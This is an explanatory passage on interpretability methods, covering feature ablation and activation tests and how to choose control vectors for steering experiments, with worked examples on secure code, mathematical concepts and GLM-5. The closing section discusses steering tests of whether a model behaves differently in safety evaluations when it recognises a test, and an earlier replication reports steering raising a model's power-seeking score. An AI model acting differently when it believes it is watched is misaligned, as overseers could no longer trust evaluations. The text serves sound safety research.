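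Adding a concept where it is absent provides different evidence from removing it. The Pythia study activated each feature where it was normally inactive and checked whether this helped the model predict the concept. It did for 65% of the 405 features, including 100 of the 222 that ablation had not supported. For some of those 100, backup pathways may have compensated for the ablation, or the ablation test may have had too little statistical power to detect an effect.

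A feature could also pass the second test even if the model never relies on it, because a vector that points towards a token's output direction can raise that token's probability. The researchers had no matched controls for this test, so they could not measure how often an unrelated feature would pass. Neither intervention supported the remaining 30% of features.

### Choosing control vectors for steering

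Comparing a steered model with an unsteered one tests a self-contained null hypothesis, that the vector has no effect. This null is easy to reject, because almost any vector that is long enough changes a model's output. Comparing the vector with control vectors tests the competitive null, that it has no more effect than the controls, so what the result means depends on how the analyst makes the controls.

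| Control vector | What a larger effect than the control's supports |
|---|---|
| Gaussian random direction | The output is more sensitive to this direction than to most others |
| Direction from an unrelated contrast | The effect is larger than that of an arbitrary difference between two sets of texts |
| Another concept's vector, built with the same baseline | The effect does not come from what all vectors built this way have in common |

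All of these controls should match the concept vector in length, layer and token positions, but some are still stricter than others. A Gaussian direction is less strict because it mostly does not lie along the directions in which the activations vary, whereas a random CAV or a difference between the activations on two sets of real texts tends to.

#### Random vectors and secure code

Wendlinger and colleagues compared their security vector with five random vectors of the same length in Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark has 91 programming tasks, and the table shows the average percentages.

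| Condition | Code that works | Working code that is secure | Code that works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vector | 78.8 | 61.9 | 52.9 |
| No steering | 75.9 | 61.5 | 49.7 |
| Random vectors | 75.6 | 60.9 | 49.0 |

The security vector raised the share of code that was both working and secure by about three points, while the random vectors slightly lowered it. This is some evidence that the direction has an unusual effect, but not that the effect concerns security. The share of *working* code that was secure hardly changed, and the differences in that column are well within the confidence intervals. Most of the improvement seems to come from the model writing more working code.

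A vector that represents security should make code less secure when it is subtracted. In Llama 3.1, the share of code that was both working and secure was 50.6% with the vector subtracted, slightly higher than with no steering. In Mistral, the share was 48.7% with the vector added, 44.2% without it and 37.1% with it subtracted, which is closer to what a security vector should produce. But the researchers tested random vectors only in Llama 3.1.

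Five random vectors are also too few for a ranking test, because the p-value would be 0.17 even if the security vector ranked above all of them. An analyst should report each vector's result separately, since an average doesn't show the spread.

A reader's replication of *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* also used a Gaussian vector as a control. The target vector raised a model's power-seeking score from 19 to 33 and lowered its agreeableness score from 77 to 62. With the Gaussian vector, the scores were 24 and 78. The target vector had a larger effect than the Gaussian one, but this doesn't show whether another meaningful vector would have done the same.

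#### Steering with mathematical concepts

*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) studied vectors for concepts such as "ring" and "metric space" in two language models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each vector was the average activation on texts about one concept minus the average over all the concepts. Gangloff compared these with vectors for emotions, built the same way from stories and dialogues.

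One experiment measured how much each vector promoted the concept's own name. Gangloff ranked all tokens by how much the vector raised their probability, so a rank of 1 means the name (or its first token) gained the most. The table gives median ranks at two steering strengths.

| Concept vector | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 46–60 | 20–40 |
| Mathematical concepts named by a common word, such as "ring" | 160–200 | 1,900–3,700 |
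| Other mathematical concepts | 1,500–3,800 | 16,000–29,000 |

Random directions gave median ranks between 3,500 and 106,000 across the models and groups. In the 32B model, the vectors for most mathematical concepts gave ranks within that range.

Gangloff also calculated a "writing vector" for each name, the direction that most raises the name's score, and this vector put the name at a median rank of 1. The mathematical concept vectors were almost at right angles to their writing vectors, with median cosines of 0.01 to 0.02. A concept vector with a cosine of 0.01 moves the activations only a hundredth as far in the writing vector's direction as the writing vector does, so it would need to be about 100 times as strong to raise the name's score equally. The text becomes incoherent at much lower strengths.

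A direction that detects a concept well can therefore be poor at steering the model with it, so weak steering doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. In the 32B model, a probe distinguished true statements, such as that the integers form an abelian group, from near misses with an AUC of about 0.98. The ordinary concept vectors were close to chance at recognising which objects belonged to a structure.

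#### Checking the measure as well as the vector

Gangloff measured the effect of steering on text in two ways. The first, the "readout", was the projection of the finished text's activations onto the concept vector when the model reread the text without steering. The second was another language model's comparison of steered and unsteered text. The readout depends on the vector under test, so it can change even if a reader would notice no difference in the text.

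As a positive control for both measures, Gangloff inserted real sentences about the concept into unsteered answers to ordinary questions. One sentence that didn't name the concept raised the readout by 0.15 standard deviations, and the judge detected it. Steering raised the readout by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge found almost no difference. This negative result is more convincing because the judge could detect a single sentence of real content.

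The check also showed that, in texts already about a closely related concept, the judge responded to inserted sentences only when they named the target concept. In those texts, subtracting a concept's vector lowered the judge's score by 0.18, but subtracting random directions lowered it by 0.11, so more than half of the apparent effect was not specific to the concept.

Very strong steering produced misleading readouts. Subtracting a concept's vector should lower that concept's readout, but at high strengths the readout rose by 28 to 209 standard deviations. The readouts of other concepts also rose, and the completions Gangloff inspected were incoherent. An analyst should therefore test a range of strengths and check that the text remains coherent at each one.

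#### Why random directions can miss a shared effect

The choice of baseline can make vectors for many concepts have the same effect. When Gangloff subtracted the average for generic mathematical text instead of the average over all concepts, the vectors for different concepts had a mean cosine similarity of 0.68 to 0.79. At high strength, these vectors made the model write mostly connectives, such as "so" and "therefore", while random directions did not.

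Comparing the vector for "ring" with vectors for unrelated concepts, built with the same baseline, would show that the connectives were not related to rings. An analyst who compared it only with random directions might conclude that they were. Subtracting the average over all concepts removes the component that the concept vectors share.

Interventions can also share an effect because of how the analyst carries them out. In another experiment, the Pythia study tested whether a map between two models' activations was correct. It changed the activations in one model, used the map to make the corresponding change in the other, and compared the effects on the outputs. An early version replaced the activations at every position, which pushed both models towards the same common words. A meaningless control then scored 0.70, compared with 0.39 for the real map. When the study changed only one position,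 controls scored at most 0.23 and real maps at least 0.67.

#### An unrelated contrast in GLM-5

In 2026, a team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated an Anthropic steering experiment on the language model GLM-5. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that a vector from an unrelated contrast changed the model's behaviour in a safety test about as much as the vector for the target concept, "this is a test". The team still believes Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour when a model recognises a test, but it wants more evidence and urges caution about safety claims that rely on steering.

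The finding weakens the inference from "this vector changed the behaviour" to "this concept controls the behaviour". It doesn't show that recognising a test has no influence, since two different vectors can both have real effects. Results may also depend on the model and the controls. In a passage about a Claude model, *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that random controls had substantially smaller effects than the target vector.

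Smith also reports that unrelated vectors shifted GLM-5's behaviour in both directions. As with random CAVs, an analyst should therefore rank the size of the target vector's effect among those of many unrelated vectors, rather than compare it with their average effect.
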